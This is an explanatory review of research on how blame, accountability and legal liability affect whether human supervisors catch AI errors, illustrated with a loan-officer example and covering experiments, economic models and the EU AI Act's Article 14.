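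Skitka, Cymek and Goulas all varied whether people worked with a machine, or thought they did, but not how much blame people expected the machine to take if something went wrong. A person who relies on an aid because it is usually right would behave the same way even if nobody ever blamed machines, so these studies don't show whether expected blame affects how carefully people check for errors.

To test whether the blame people expect to receive affects how many errors they catch, researchers could ask loan officers to review applications with an AI system that is usually right, after planting some errors that the payslips plainly contradict. Before starting, each officer would read how a panel of managers had judged earlier mistakes. Half would read about managers who put a lot of blame on the software, and half about managers who put almost none on it. To avoid deceiving anyone, the researchers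 could recruit real managers of both kinds and have each panel judge the officers who read about it.

An officer who reads that managers blame the software might expect a smaller penalty for missing an error, but she might also trust the software less. To separate these effects, the researchers could set the penalty independently of the managers' views, charging some officers £2 for a missed error and others £10. They could also show all the officers the same record of the system's accuracy and, before giving them any applications, ask how reliable they think it is.

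This would produce four groups:

| | Managers put little blame on the AI | Managers put a lot of blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed error costs the officer £10 | Group A | Group B |
| Missed error costs the officer £2 | Group C | Group D |

If officers in groups C and D checked less than those in A and B, but blaming the AI made no difference, then only what officers stood to lose would be affecting how much they checked. Blaming AI systems would then be harmless unless it also reduced the consequences for supervisors. If group B checked less than group A, blaming the AI would be weakening supervision even when officers had just as much to lose. If group B checked more, the opposite prediction would be right, and the officers' ratings of the system's reliability would help show whether distrust was the reason.

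The circuit-board experiment shows why researchers would need to do more than count the payslips officers opened. After some of the files, they would also need to ask what income the payslip had shown. An officer who opened it but cannot remember the figure probably looked without reading. One who remembers the right figure and still accepted the refusal noticed the contradiction, or could have, and chose not to act on it. Better attention would help the first officer but not necessarily the second.

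Asking officers how much blame they expect might make them more careful. The researchers could check for this by asking only some of them before the task and comparing their behavior with the others'. They would also need many more people than most of these experiments had. They would need nearly 800 officers to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between those who expected the AI to take a lot of blame and those who did not. The circuit board inspection experiment had 42 students.

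## Does making supervisors answerable make them check more?

If supervisors check less when they expect to escape blame, they should check more when they expect to answer for their work. Researchers can test this more easily than the effect of blaming the AI, because they can tell some participants that they will be formally interviewed about their work. If those participants check more, it becomes more plausible that expected blame affects checking. If even a formal interview makes no difference, a slightly smaller share of the blame probably wouldn't either.

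### Students and pilots

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), using a flight simulator with an imperfect monitoring aid. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, the speed of their responses or how well they tracked a target. A comparison group was accountable for none of these. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or tracking did not reduce these errors.

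So it matters what a supervisor has to answer for. A loan officer whose manager asks only how many files she closed is accountable, but opening payslips takes time and lowers the number she can close.

An earlier report on this line of research, *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), described two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who "perceived themselves as accountable" for their accuracy or performance showed less automation bias. But they may not be the same people whom the researchers made accountable. A careful student might feel accountable for any task, and would probably have checked the gauges anyway.

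In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated scenarios in which the automation gave them opportunities to make omission and commission errors. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors.

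The second finding is a correlation, because nobody assigned pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check their instruments, without either causing the other. Pilots who had just caught several failures may also have found it easier to describe themselves as accountable than pilots who had missed them. Mosier's group looked for the pattern only after the planned comparison had shown no effect, which makes it more likely that the pattern arose by chance. Some of the same doubts apply to Skitka's correlation between off-loading responsibility and making errors.

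The planned comparison is better evidence, though it doesn't show that accountability has no effect on pilots. Airline pilots are hard to recruit in large numbers, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. They also answer to their airline, their regulator and their passengers every working day, so having to explain themselves to a researcher might add very little. Students in a simulator aren't used to that kind of accountability, and they face no consequences if the simulated aircraft crashes. A loan officer who has worked under a manager for ten years is probably more like the pilots, so if her bank announces a new review of her decisions, her checking may improve less than the student experiment suggests.

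### Orders and reminders

Employers may prefer a cheaper measure, such as telling supervisors that checking is their duty. In her NASA experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka also varied the training that students received. Each version went to 32 crews, who then had six opportunities to follow a wrong instruction from the aid:

| What the training said | Average commission errors |
|---|---|
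| You can check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| You must check them | 3.31 |
| You must check them, and these are the errors people tend to make with such aids | 2.59 |

Skitka concluded that ordering students to check did not help but that teaching them about the errors did. The teaching group made significantly fewer commission errors than the group told only that it could check. The evidence that the order didn't help is weaker, because crews who received it made about half an error fewer than those who did not. That difference could be chance, or a modest benefit that 32 crews were too few to establish. The gap between 3.31 and 2.59 could also be chance, by a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. Showing the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions made no detectable difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors, which makes some sense because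 a student can't check an instruction that the aid never gives.

*Check the box!* describes a similar experiment with AI-based hiring software. Participants read either general information about the system, a warning that it could make errors, or a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. They then used a dashboard to choose suitable applicants. Only the warning made people check more, although the researchers had expected the reminder to do so too. Participants who checked more chose more suitable applicants, so checking seems to have helped.

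This result doesn't fit well with the idea that supervisors neglect their checks because they feel the decision isn't theirs. If that were the main problem, reminding them that the decision was theirs should have helped. The result fits better with the opposite prediction, that blaming an AI makes people watch it more closely, because thinking about the system's errors did lead people to check. But the warning didn't ask anyone to blame the system. A bank could tell its officers that the software misreads certain payslips without blaming the software.

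An order or a reminder does not make a person accountable. An officer may read in a manual that she is responsible for every decision without anyone ever asking her about one.

### Who asks, and about what

Psychologists studied accountability for years before applying it to automation. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In his account, people think more self-critically if they expect to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and if they feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He calls this "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

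Not knowing the reviewer's views helps because people can't simply say what the reviewer wants to hear. Suppose the loan officer knows that her manager chose the software and is proud of it. Her safest course is to agree with the software, which she can do without opening a file. If she doesn't know what the reviewer thinks, she has to imagine the objections a critical person might raise, and the most obvious is that she didn't look at the payslips.

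Timing matters for a similar reason. An officer who learns about the review before she reads the file can still change her mind. If she learns about it after refusing the loan, she may spend her effort justifying the refusal.

Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, summarizes Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of this research. The review concluded that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and do not know the views of whoever they must answer to. Wilkins objects that people at work usually do know who that is, because it is their manager. A bank could come closer to these conditions by having auditors from another branch pick files at random, but officers would soon learn what the auditors liked.

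The reviewer can ask the officer either to explain how she reached her decision (process accountability) or to answer for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Researchers have often favoured process accountability, arguing that people who worry about results become anxious and cling to failing decisions. But in a ten-month forecasting tournament with over a thousand participants, forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, and the gap widened over time. Those judged on their methods were better at sharing useful knowledge with others, though.

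Forecasters find out whether they were right about every question, but a bank finds out only whether the borrowers it approved repay. A loan officer judged on outcomes would therefore hear about her wrongful approvals but almost never about her wrongful refusals. That gives her a reason to refuse more people, and no reason to open the payslips of those she refuses. To hold her accountable for wrongful refusals, the bank would have to recheck the evidence in the refused files.

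Judging people by results can even discourage them from looking at relevant evidence. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked participants to act as lenders, using an AI that predicted which borrowers would default. Explanations of the predictions sometimes revealed that the AI penalized non-White or female borrowers, and participants who saw this were more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they still wanted the predictions but avoided the explanations. They avoided them less when the explanations seemed purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden, so they had probably been avoiding an uncomfortable choice between fairness and money. Paying people a bonus is different from requiring them to explain their decisions, but a bank that judged loan officers only on repayments might also discourage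 them from finding out that its software discriminates.

### Protecting oneself

A supervisor who expects to answer for her work can respond by doing it better or by making herself harder to criticize. Hall (2015) describes a "dark side" of accountability, citing earlier studies that linked it to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. Accountability has reduced some cognitive biases and made others worse.

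*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, lists both "defensive rejection" and "excessive conformity" among the problems of accountability for AI-assisted decisions. An officer who expects criticism for trusting a machine might overrule sound recommendations to show her independence, while one who expects criticism for overruling it might accept recommendations she doubts. The punishment experiment by Leib and colleagues suggests that the second fear may be reasonable, since judges were harsher on people who ignored good advice than on those who followed bad advice. Making an officer more accountable to a manager who thinks this way could increase commission errors.

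Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) describes a field study, lasting several years, of employees in banking, recruitment and biotechnology who had to explain and defend decisions made by AI. The employees rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. They reinterpreted it, reshaped it and sometimes hid it to protect their credibility, depending largely on whom they answered to and whom they had to convince.

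Some of this reshaping may have been useful, since an employee who rewrites a poor recommendation has at least read it. But an officer who quietly replaces the software's bad reasons with better ones may correct more errors while reporting fewer, because her manager sees a good decision and the developer never hears about the bad reasons. These employees were also defending decisions they had not made and often did not fully understand, which left them fewer honest ways to respond. An officer who can open the payslips and change the decision has less need to hide anything. The field study did not assign employees to different levels of accountability, so it can't show how much of their behaviour accountability caused.

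### Stakes without a reviewer

Experiments with AI users have more often varied people's rewards than whom they must answer to. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes one in which participants could earn a bonus for correctly solving mazes with an AI's help. When participants had more to gain, they accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes. This supports the assumption that people check more carefully when errors have consequences for them. But experiments with bonuses can't show how blame would affect checking, because a person may care much more about a bonus than about a stranger's opinion, or the reverse.

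Comparing different studies gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for small payments, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts on tasks close to their own jobs. The survey suggests that automation bias in earlier studies may have arisen largely because participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly.

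Experts also know more, so they may reject a bad recommendation because they recognize it as bad, regardless of how much they care about the experiment. But many of the teachers and radiologists in earlier experiments accepted an AI's mistakes despite their expertise.

Wilkins tested the effect of accountability on 40 people, who played a game in which they shared resources with an AI partner. Half expected to be interviewed afterwards about their decisions. *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, apparently about the same experiment, reports that those expecting an interview took longer over their decisions, shared more with the AI and scored lower than the other group, while their AI partners scored higher. The two groups felt equally prepared to justify what they had done.

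The slower decisions don't necessarily show greater care, because the game measured cooperation, not whether players noticed an AI's mistakes. The comparison group had also heard that nobody was collecting data, so they may have rushed through the session without taking it seriously. Any difference could come from that group's carelessness as much as from the other group's accountability. Wilkins analysed eleven outcomes and found significant differences in three. With so many outcomes, it would not be surprising to find one significant difference by chance.

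Before running this experiment, Wilkins found only two published studies of accountability in work with automation. One was the experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, and the other, by Shah and Bliss in 2017, also found that accountable people performed better. In earlier accountability research, the researcher was usually present as an authority figure, which may have made participants more obedient than they would be alone at a desk. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long the effects last. Expecting an interview can keep a student alert for an hour, but an officer who has had forty uneventful reviews may stop preparing for the next one.

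### Blaming the officer and blaming the software

The student experiment is good evidence that the right kind of accountability can reduce errors, at least for a short time and among people who otherwise had little accountability. To conclude that blaming an AI would increase errors, we would also have to assume that putting more blame on the AI amounts to taking some accountability away from its supervisor.

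Blaming the software may not make supervisors any less answerable. An officer's manager can blame the software severely and still call her in to explain why she never opened the file. Even if she expects less blame, she still has to prepare for that interview, and the preparation may be what makes people careful. An accountable officer knows that someone will look at her work and has a reason to remember how she did it, even when the public is angry at the software.

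Blaming the AI also warns the officer that the software makes mistakes, which is the main reason to expect that blaming it would make her check more carefully. Telling her that she will face an interview gives her no information about the software, so an experiment that raises only the human's accountability doesn't test the effect of that warning.

Gaining and losing accountability may not have equal effects either. The pilots did not change much when the researchers made them more accountable, perhaps because they were already accountable for a lot. They might have changed a great deal if their airline had promised never to discuss an error again. So the null result with pilots is only weak evidence that a supervisor can safely be relieved of accountability.

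*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Dharanikota and Ilango, 2026) describes a registered experiment that comes closer to the question. Participants forecast product demand with the help of an AI tool. Some read that they are responsible for the tool's errors, and others read that an outside analytics team is. The researchers separately vary what participants read about the tool's development and reliability, to compare the effects of trust and accountability. A second experiment will divide accountability into who bears the blame (which they call liability), whether anyone monitors performance, and whether users can challenge the AI. The trial is due to finish in December 2027.

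The main measure is how far each participant moves toward the AI's forecast:

weight on advice = (final forecast − initial forecast) / (AI's forecast − initial forecast)

Someone who first predicts sales of 100 units, sees the AI predict 200 and settles on 150 gives the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 1 means adopting the AI's figure, and 0 means ignoring it. If the people who are not responsible for the AI's errors give its advice more weight, that will give the suspected chain some support.

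This measure records reliance rather than checking. A participant who examines the AI's forecast carefully and finds it sound will have the same weight as one who copies it without thinking. The researchers will also record how accurate the forecasts are, which should help if the AI makes errors that participants can recognize. Another difficulty is that the story about the analytics team describes it as monitoring and correcting the AI. People may reasonably rely more on a tool that experts are watching, regardless of who would be blamed for its errors.

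Each experiment is planned for about 400 people in five groups. A comparison between two groups of 80 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations, so the second experiment could miss a smaller effect of blame. In the first experiment, blame also moves from the participant to other people, who could be disciplined for the error and might fix the tool. But an officer who expects her manager to blame the software itself may have nobody else whose job is to catch what she misses.

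## What happens to checking when legal liability is shared?

The law can make the user of an AI system pay for the harm it causes, make the developer pay, or split the cost between them. Economists have modelled how each arrangement should affect a user's care, including how moving responsibility away from a supervisor could weaken her checking and when a better AI system would make up for it.

### An illustration

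Suppose a bank's AI system gets 5% of its recommendations wrong, and every error that the loan officer fails to catch does £1,000 of harm. These figures are only an illustration, not estimates from a real bank. The officer pays a share s of the harm and chooses her catch rate e, the fraction of errors she finds. Checking costs her (c/2)e² per file in time and effort, where c is £100. Finding half of the errors costs £12.50 a file and finding all of them costs £50, because the last ones are the hardest to find. If p is the error rate and H the harm, her expected cost per file is:

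s·p·(1 − e)·H + (c/2)·e²

Raising the catch rate slightly saves her money at the rate spH and costs her effort at the rate ce. She stops where the two are equal:

e = spH/c

An officer who pays for all the harm catches half of the errors. If she pays for half of it, she catches a quarter. What reaches customers then depends on who pays the other half:

| Who pays for the harm | Errors in 1,000 files | Share caught | Errors that get through |
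|---|---|---|---|
| Officer pays all | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| Officer pays half, developer pays half and halves the error rate | 25 | 12.5% | about 22 |
| Officer pays half, "the machine" owes half and pays nothing | 50 | 25% | 37.5 |

If the developer improves the system, the officer checks even less because there are fewer errors to find, but fewer errors reach customers overall. The error rate has to fall a long way, from 5% to about 2.9%, before the number reaching customers is back to 25.

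If the other half of the liability is assigned to the machine, the customers bear that half of the loss. A court could not divide liability that way, and the mock jurors who had assigned fault to an AI had to reassign it to somebody else. A bank could do something similar by counting only half of each software-related mistake against the officer. In the illustration, this lets through 50% more errors but raises the total cost by only about 8%, from £37,500 to £40,625 per 1,000 files, because the officer also spends less time checking.

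The officer doesn't know the true error rate, so she acts on the one she believes. Suppose blaming the AI halves the share of the harm she expects to pay for, but also convinces her that the AI is wrong 10% of the time instead of 5%. These changes cancel out, so she checks as much as before. If she instead comes to believe it is wrong 15% of the time, she checks more and catches three-quarters of the errors. In this model, blaming the AI weakens checking only if it reduces her expected share of the harm by a larger factor than it increases the error rate she suspects.

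### Users who overrate themselves or the AI

People may not be able to choose their level of attention as freely as this officer does. *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2024) models a system that handles some situations alone and hands the rest to a human, like a partly automated car. It assumes that users pay less attention as the system becomes more autonomous. In its opening example, a human intervention causes 10 units of harm on average without AI, 20 with a slightly autonomous system and 30 with a highly autonomous one. But the human has to intervene every time without AI, 60% of the time with the slightly autonomous system and 20% of the time with the highly autonomous one. Expected harm is therefore 10, 12 and 6, so the least attentive users cause the least harm.

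In the main version of this model, liability cannot change how attentive users are. It affects only the system's autonomy, its price and who buys it. A manufacturer that pays for more of the harm may invest more in autonomy, but it may also raise the price. If the price rises, "naive" users, who don't realize that their attention lapses, go without the system because they think they would do no harm by themselves and so see less benefit in it.

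Obidzinski and Oytana then let users make an effort to be more attentive, and assume that all users know their own limits. Attention rises with the user's share of liability, but by less when the system is more autonomous. The illustration gives a similar result. Halving the officer's share of liability lowers her catch rate by 25 percentage points when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but by 12.5 points when it is wrong 2.5% of the time.

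Making users fully liable is the best rule in this version. Users will pay more for a system that helps them avoid damages, so the manufacturer has a reason to improve it even though it never pays compensation. The argument depends on users foreseeing the harm. A naive user doesn't expect to cause any, so liability gives her no reason to be careful.

In a later paper, *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) study a different mistake, in which users think an AI is more accurate than it is. Full user liability is again the best rule if users judge the AI correctly. If they overrate it, they make too little effort even when they are fully liable. In the illustration, a fully liable officer who thinks the error rate is 2.5% when it is 5% catches a quarter of the errors, no more than an officer who judges the AI correctly and bears half the liability.

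This problem can be worst with very good systems. Suppose users overrate accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. If the AI is 90% accurate, they think it errs 9.1% of the time instead of 10%, which hardly matters. If it is 99% accurate, they think it errs 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, so they see only a tenth as much reason to check as they should.

Moving some liability to the manufacturer directly makes these users even less careful, but it can also make them more careful by changing how much the manufacturer spends on accuracy. If users' opinion of the AI rises faster than its true accuracy, a manufacturer that pays no damages spends too much on accuracy, because each real improvement impresses customers more than it should. Making the manufacturer liable reduces this overspending, so the AI becomes somewhat less accurate and users take more care. If this increase in care outweighs the direct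 effect, sharing liability makes users more careful overall. If users' opinion instead rises more slowly than accuracy, the manufacturer spends too little, and making it liable may or may not correct that.

Overestimation is therefore a reason to consider sharing liability, but not a sufficient one, and a legislator would need to know a lot about how users form their opinions of an AI. Users differed widely in the studies that Obidzinski and Oytana review. Managers relied too heavily on AI advice in one study, radiologists used it too little in another, and social workers in a third showed no significant bias in either direction. Users who underrate an AI would check too much under full liability, so if blaming a system makes people unfairly suspicious of it, this model predicts that they will waste effort on checking rather than neglect it.

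### Developers whose improvements nobody can see

In both of these models, users can tell, at least roughly, when an AI gets better. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) assumes they can't. An expert, such as a doctor, chooses between a safe option and a risky one that may harm somebody else. She can buy an AI's recommendation and then pay to verify it. Verification exposes some of the AI's fabrications and never raises a false alarm. The developer privately decides how much to spend on accuracy.

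If the expert is liable, she verifies the AI's recommendation whenever doing so has a net benefit to society. But the developer spends nothing on accuracy, because customers won't pay extra for an improvement they can't see and the expert pays for the errors. If the developer is liable, it does invest in accuracy, but the expert has less reason to verify anything. De Chiara's group concludes that making the expert liable can be the better rule only if it induces her to check. If she would accept the recommendation anyway, it makes more sense to hold the developer liable, so that it improves the product.

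A liable expert checks the AI's recommendations only when the AI is moderately accurate. The expert ignores a very poor system and follows a very good one without verifying it. In the one example the paper graphs, its formulas imply that a liable expert would verify favourable recommendations from an AI that is right between about 57% and 95% of the time. Yet making the developer liable becomes the better rule once the AI is right about 83% of the time. Under that rule, the expert stops verifying altogether, but the developer raises the AI's accuracy to about 88%. The percentages come from invented inputs and would be different for a real bank or hospital, but the example shows that a liability rule can end supervision that was catching errors and leave society no worse off.

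De Chiara and colleagues also consider what happens when nobody is liable, which is the closest of their cases to blaming a machine that pays no damages. The expert then checks as little as she would if the developer were liable, and the developer invests as little as it would if the expert were liable.

Even an expert who isn't liable may keep checking the AI's recommendations, because a bad outcome also damages her reputation and may trouble her conscience. If these concerns are strong enough, she checks whoever pays the compensation. She may even check too much, by using and verifying an AI so inaccurate that a liable expert would have ignored it. Blame could also affect checking through reputation, without any change in the law. If the public blames the AI and thinks no worse of the expert, she has less reason to verify its advice, even if she owes the same compensation as before.

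A legislature could try to make both users and developers careful by requiring the developer to pay only if the expert had verified the recommendation. This rule produces more checking, but some of it is worthless. If a court can establish that the expert ran a check but not what she found, an expert with little reputation to lose may verify the recommendation, discover that it is a fabrication and go ahead anyway, knowing that the developer will pay. A loan officer could similarly open every payslip just to leave a record of checking, and approve whatever the software recommends.

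In this model, when experts become better at spotting fabrications, the developer may also settle for a less accurate AI because it can rely on the experts to catch more errors. Some developers take on liability voluntarily. Microsoft, for example, has promised to protect paying customers who face copyright claims over material that its AI generates. De Chiara's group suggests that such a promise could commit the company to investing more in avoiding infringement. By the same logic, it also gives customers less reason to check for infringement.

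### Wrongful refusals

Neither model of AI advice captures the loan officer's mistake well. In both, the danger comes mainly from accepting a recommendation to take a risk, which for a bank means approving a loan. Obidzinski and Oytana count the benefit lost when someone wrongly plays safe, but their user always follows a recommendation to play safe, however much effort she makes. Their user also takes the AI's prediction as given. A doctor in their model accepts the AI's view that a patient has a disease and investigates whether the treatment would help, whereas the loan officer needs to check whether the AI read the payslip correctly.

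The model by De Chiara and colleagues is closer to the officer's task, because the expert checks the recommendation itself. But the safe option in the model harms nobody, so a man who loses a house because of a wrongful refusal does not count as a victim. When the risky option is worth choosing even without the AI, the expert may double-check advice against it. She checks to the same extent whether she or the developer is liable, because she could not make the developer pay if she ignored a warning that turned out to be right. If wrongly refused applicants rarely receive compensation, dividing liability differently would do little to make the officer open their payslips. She would need some other reason, such as a manager who reviews refusals.

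### Do people respond to liability like this?

These papers calculate what users would do if they weighed costs as the models assume, but do not test the predictions on people. The maze experiment with bonuses and the student experiment on accountability support the basic idea. However, they used a bonus and an interview, whereas a lawsuit may come years after the mistake or not at all.

Higher stakes may not be enough to make people supervise AI carefully. Drivers who stop watching the road risk their own lives as well as other people's. Yet Obidzinski and Oytana report in their paper on inattention that American safety agencies have investigated widespread misuse of Tesla's Autopilot by overconfident and inattentive drivers. After a 2019 crash that killed two people in another car, California prosecuted the driver who had been using the system. Lawyers also have a lot to lose from an unchecked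 mistake, yet a New York lawyer cited legal precedents that ChatGPT had invented.

Cases like these show that people can fail to check even when they have strong reason to. They don't show that liability has no effect, because crash reports leave out drivers who avoided a crash by staying alert for fear of a lawsuit. Either kind of overconfidence described in the models could explain the failures. A driver who believes that the car won't make a mistake, or that she could take over in time, doesn't expect to be held liable.

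Supervisors may also respond weakly because the errors are hard to find. The physicians who listened to heart sounds with a failing AI often could not tell that it was malfunctioning. Suppose that checking in the illustration costs ten times as much, so that c is £1,000. An officer who pays for all the harm then catches only 5% of the errors, so 47.5 out of 50 get through. An officer who pays for half catches 2.5%, so 48.75 get through. Sharing liability therefore makes little difference to the number of errors missed.

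The models assume that the person who checks also pays for missed errors, but when that person is an employee, the employer often pays instead. If the bank compensates the applicant, the officer has a reason to change her behaviour only if the bank gives her one. The bank might discipline her for missed errors, make checking easier by giving her fewer files or better tools, or treat compensation as a business expense and change nothing. A fair test of the models in a bank or a hospital would therefore have to record what the employer did after a change in the law, as well as how many errors its staff caught.

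The second experiment planned by Dharanikota and Ilango should help separate the effect of bearing the blame from that of being monitored. Until its results are available, it is reasonable to expect that people with more to lose will check somewhat more if they can recognize the errors. How much more is unknown, and courts and banks shouldn't rely on the exact thresholds in the models.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

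The European Union has separate rules for supervisors' ability to check AI systems and for who pays for harm. The AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended to July 2026, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and ignore, overrule or stop the system. Developers must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

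These are mostly things that an overseer must be able to do, so an officer could have all the required tools and training and still approve a refusal without opening the file. The article requires an actual check only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm the identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

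The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan among the high-risk uses, so the article covers a system like the one in the loan example. The article does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list, and until 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A private bank already using a system before December 2027 may be exempt for longer, because the Act will cover older systems of this kind only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

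Article 14 does not mention compensation. Companies that break the Act's rules can face fines, but a fine does not compensate the man who lost his house. Other laws cover compensation, but they leave gaps. The EU revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to include software, so people harmed by a defective AI product do not have to prove that its maker was careless. A proposed AI Liability Directive would, as De Chiara's group describes it, have presumed AI operators to be at fault for a broad range of damage. The EU withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

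In the illustration, Article 14 could make checking easier and give the officer a more realistic idea of how often the software is wrong, but it would not change the share of the harm she pays for. Even so, if better tools halved the effort of checking, an officer who paid for only half of the harm would again catch half of the errors, as many as when she paid for all of it.

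## After a failure, does blaming the AI help or hinder its repair?

Suppose the man who lost the house complains, and the bank discovers that its software recorded only half of his income. The bank can have the software repaired, stop using it and let its officers assess applications unaided, or apologize to the man and carry on as before. If it only apologizes, the software will probably misread the next payslip in the same format.

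A bank manager who blames the software for a failure might angrily demand a repair or cancel the contract. Or she might conclude that computers make mistakes, nobody at the bank did anything wrong and nothing needs to change.

### Blame as a clue

In the opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that blaming an AI can help people find out what went wrong. People who blame an AI are reporting that it violated their expectations, and their complaints may show where to look for the cause. Killoran and Park therefore think that dismissing the blame as irrational wastes information. They are responding to scholars who regard such blame as scapegoating because it protects the engineers and executives whose decisions shaped the system. They agree that an AI cannot be morally responsible, and that companies can use "the algorithm made the decision"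 as an excuse.

They propose sorting complaints into three kinds:

| Kind of blame | Typical complaint | What it may point to |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system explains too little |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | People have lost authority they need |
| Condemnation | "it should never allow that to happen" | The system crossed a moral or safety boundary |

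This could help the bank. If many refused applicants complain that they don't understand the decision, the bank might start listing the income it used in every refusal letter. With such a letter, the man would have seen at once that the figure was wrong. If officers complain that they cannot change a refusal, the bank might find that its screen has no working override.

The article contains no new data. Killoran and Park cite earlier research to support their claim that people see human-like agency in modern AI, and they base their three categories on earlier studies of blame, including Killoran's doctoral dissertation. They propose that each kind of complaint usually accompanies a particular kind of failure, and that institutions can repair systems faster by sorting complaints this way, but they don't show that either is true.

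The same complaint can also have several causes. An applicant knows very little about how a bank reached its decision, so he may make the same complaint, that he doesn't know how the system works, whether it misread his payslip, misjudged his risk of default or correctly turned him down. An officer who says she couldn't change the decision might be describing a badly designed screen, but she has just as much reason to say so if she could have changed it and didn't. Researchers could test the categories on failures whose causes investigators have already established, by checking whether people who know only the complaints can guess those causes better than chance.

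Killoran and Park seem to disagree with the scholars they criticize less about blame than about how institutions will respond to it. Blaming the software may lead to a repair if the bank then investigates, but if the bank stops there, nobody will ask why the software misread the payslip or why the officer didn't notice.

### Learning from one's own failures

Psychologists have a general reason to expect people to learn less when they can blame something else. People tend to credit their successes to their own ability and effort, and to blame their failures on bad luck or difficult circumstances. Someone who blames circumstances for her failure sees little reason to change what she does, and an officer who works with an AI can always blame the AI.

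Myers, Staats and Gino (2014), in *'My Bad!'*, predicted that people are more likely to attribute a failure to themselves when it is clear who was responsible for the task, and that those who do put more effort into learning from it. They report support from both field and laboratory data. If they are right, sharing a decision with an AI could weaken learning by making responsibility ambiguous, even if nobody sets out to blame the AI.

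KC, Staats and Gino, in *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, looked for signs of the same tendency among heart surgeons. They analysed 6,516 operations that 71 Massachusetts surgeons performed between 1999 and 2009, using a technique, new when the records began, for bypassing blocked arteries while the heart is still beating. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital afterwards. They then estimated how the odds of death changed with the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of other surgeons at the same hospital, adjusting for the patient's age and illnesses, the surgeon, the hospital and the date.

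The published coefficients translate into these changes in the odds that a later patient would die:

| One more earlier operation | Change in the odds of death |
|---|---|
| The surgeon's own success | 0.7% lower |
| The surgeon's own failure | 19% higher |
| A colleague's success | No detectable change |
| A colleague's failure | 3.5% lower |

Surgeons did worse after their own failures and better after their colleagues' failures, although the evidence about colleagues is weaker (p < 0.10). Surgeons also appeared to learn more from their own failures if they had had more past successes. KC and his co-authors suggest that surgeons blamed their own failures on circumstances but their colleagues' failures on the colleagues themselves, and so looked harder for lessons in their colleagues' mistakes.

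However, nobody asked the surgeons what they blamed for their failures. A surgeon whose patient has just died may operate worse because she is shaken. She may also have begun to receive sicker patients without the hospital records fully showing it. The hospital might also change its procedures after one surgeon's failure, which would help the other surgeons whatever they thought had caused the failure.

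Harvard found that Francesca Gino, a co-author of both papers, had committed research misconduct, which she denies. It revoked her tenure and ended her employment in 2025, as GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reported. Neither paper is among the four at the centre of the case, all of which journals have retracted. In a project called Many Co-Authors, Gino's collaborators recorded who had collected the data for their joint papers. According to their entries, she collected none of the data for the surgery study. That is reassuring, but the project didn't vet the entries. It also covers only published work, so it doesn't show who collected the data for *'My Bad!'*, a working paper that deserves little weight until an independent team repeats the research.

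A later, independent study of cardiac surgeons, described by Carnegie Mellon University, partly supports the surgery result. It concluded that repeated failures can both help and harm a person's learning. The researchers thought that surgeons who believed more in their own ability to learn were probably more motivated and less vulnerable to biased explanations. So failure doesn't always make surgeons worse, though a simple reading of the earlier result might suggest it does.

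Chicago Booth's *Is learning from your mistakes a myth?* describes five experiments, with over 1,600 participants, in which people learned less from failure than from success. One question asked telemarketers how much money American companies lose each year through poor customer service. Each question had only two possible answers, so participants who were told they were wrong had as much information as those who were told they were right, but they often failed to work out the correct answer. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021) replicated this research in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing* and found that corrective feedback reduced the problem. A bank might therefore teach its officer more by showing her the income on the payslip beside the income the software recorded than by telling her she got the file wrong.

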